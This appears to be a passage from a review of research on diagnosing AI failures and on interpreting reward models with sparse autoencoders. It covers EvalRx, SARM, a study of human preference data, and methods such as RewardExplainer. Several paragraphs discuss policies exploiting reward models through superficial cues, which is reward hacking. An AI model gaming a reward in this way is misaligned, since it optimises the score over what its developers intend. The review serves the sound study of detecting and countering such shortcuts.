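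When the goal was to cut cost, the diagnosis traced most of the bill to the step that reads stored documents. The system moved that step to a cheaper model and adjusted the agent's instructions. On the new questions, the cost fell to 34% of the original, far outside the normal variation, and accuracy did not clearly change. But the study had no comparison in which the system made changes without a diagnosis, so it can't show how much the diagnosis contributed.

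The paper overstates one smaller result. An instruction to combine several questions into one request saved 16% when it was in the agent's main prompt but almost nothing when it was in a tool's description. The researchers conclude that the location of the repair mattered more than its wording. However, each figure comes from a single run, and identical runs differed by about as much as these two did.

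*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions on both the diagnosis and the repair. The system looks for patterns in a model's errors and turns an explanation into a specific prediction. It fixes the test and the minimum effect before running the test. It then searches for a repair, starting with changes to the prompt and moving to more invasive changes if those fail. Finally, it compares the best repair with the unchanged model on cases it did not use in the search.

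The researchers tried this on models that handle text, images and audio. Performance improved in all 12 combinations of model family and input type, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In one case, a small model read charts badly, and tests supported the explanation that it made calculation errors. A procedure that had the model transcribe the chart and then zoom in raised its accuracy from 49.2% to 79.7%, correcting 45 answers but making six correct answers wrong.

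A repair can also work when nobody has found the cause. The same model did poorly on questions about audio. Of the three explanations tested, the evidence contradicted one and was inconclusive on the other two. The system still found that having the model check its answer before committing to it raised accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%. Liu and colleagues report this as a repair without a confirmed diagnosis.

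That result raises the question of whether the diagnosis is worth the computation, since a system that tried many repairs and kept the best might do just as well. The researchers leave that comparison, with equal computation for both approaches, to future work. The evidence for the supported diagnoses is also weaker than the evidence for the repairs, because the researchers tested each explanation on the same cases that had suggested it. They did this to avoid splitting a small dataset further, and kept unseen cases only for the final check of the repair.

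### Taking a single score apart afterward

A developer who trains on a single score to keep costs low can still investigate what the score rewards. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a long list of numbers that people can't interpret into features, only a few of which are active at once. People or language models can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

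Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied this to seven datasets in which people had picked the better of two answers. They trained an autoencoder on the difference between the two answers, and a language model described each of the resulting features, such as "uses emojis". They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

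Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ answer A has than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\beta_j$ is that feature's effect. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it makes answers longer.

With an average of four active features per pair, the method achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset where raters explained their choices in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random.

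The most useful finding concerned LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbots. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and in the strongest examples, the researchers found users voting for unsafe answers over correct refusals. They reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not measurably change. A team that knew only that the reward model was unsafe would have had to find those pairs some other way.

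But a feature's name can mislead. In another dataset, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggested that the subject wasn't relevant to the questions, though a developer who saw only the feature's name might conclude that the raters disliked it. Reversing those votes would have taught the reward model to favor irrelevant remarks. The method also leaves about a third of the reward model's signal unexplained, and the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers because this kind of analysis is unlikely to detect correctness. With only 32 features per dataset, the method might well miss a habit as rare as mentioning goblins.

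Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, learns from ordinary comparisons and computes its score as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the answer and $w_i$ is its weight. This resembles a rubric, but the model finds the criteria itself. A developer can see which features raised a score and change one weight without retraining. When the researchers changed the weight of a safety feature, scores for safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores barely moved.

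SARM's readable features did not seem to reduce its accuracy. Its largest version scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a strong conventional reward model trained on similar data. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. None of these tests involved a policy trained to exploit the score.

SARM's features are also less precise than their names. One feature that increases the score is labeled "ethical considerations", but the examples that activate it include both advice never to ask for sensitive information by email and the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who increased this feature's weight to make a chatbot more ethical might get more polite closing lines.

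Other methods look for such shortcuts directly. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the preference pairs in RewardBench 2 without instructions about what to find and recovered known biases involving length, formatting and refusals. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored, identified six ways a policy might exploit the model, and then built training data to counter them. Three reward models became more resistant to superficial cues on two tests of bias, and their general ability to judge answers stayed largely intact.
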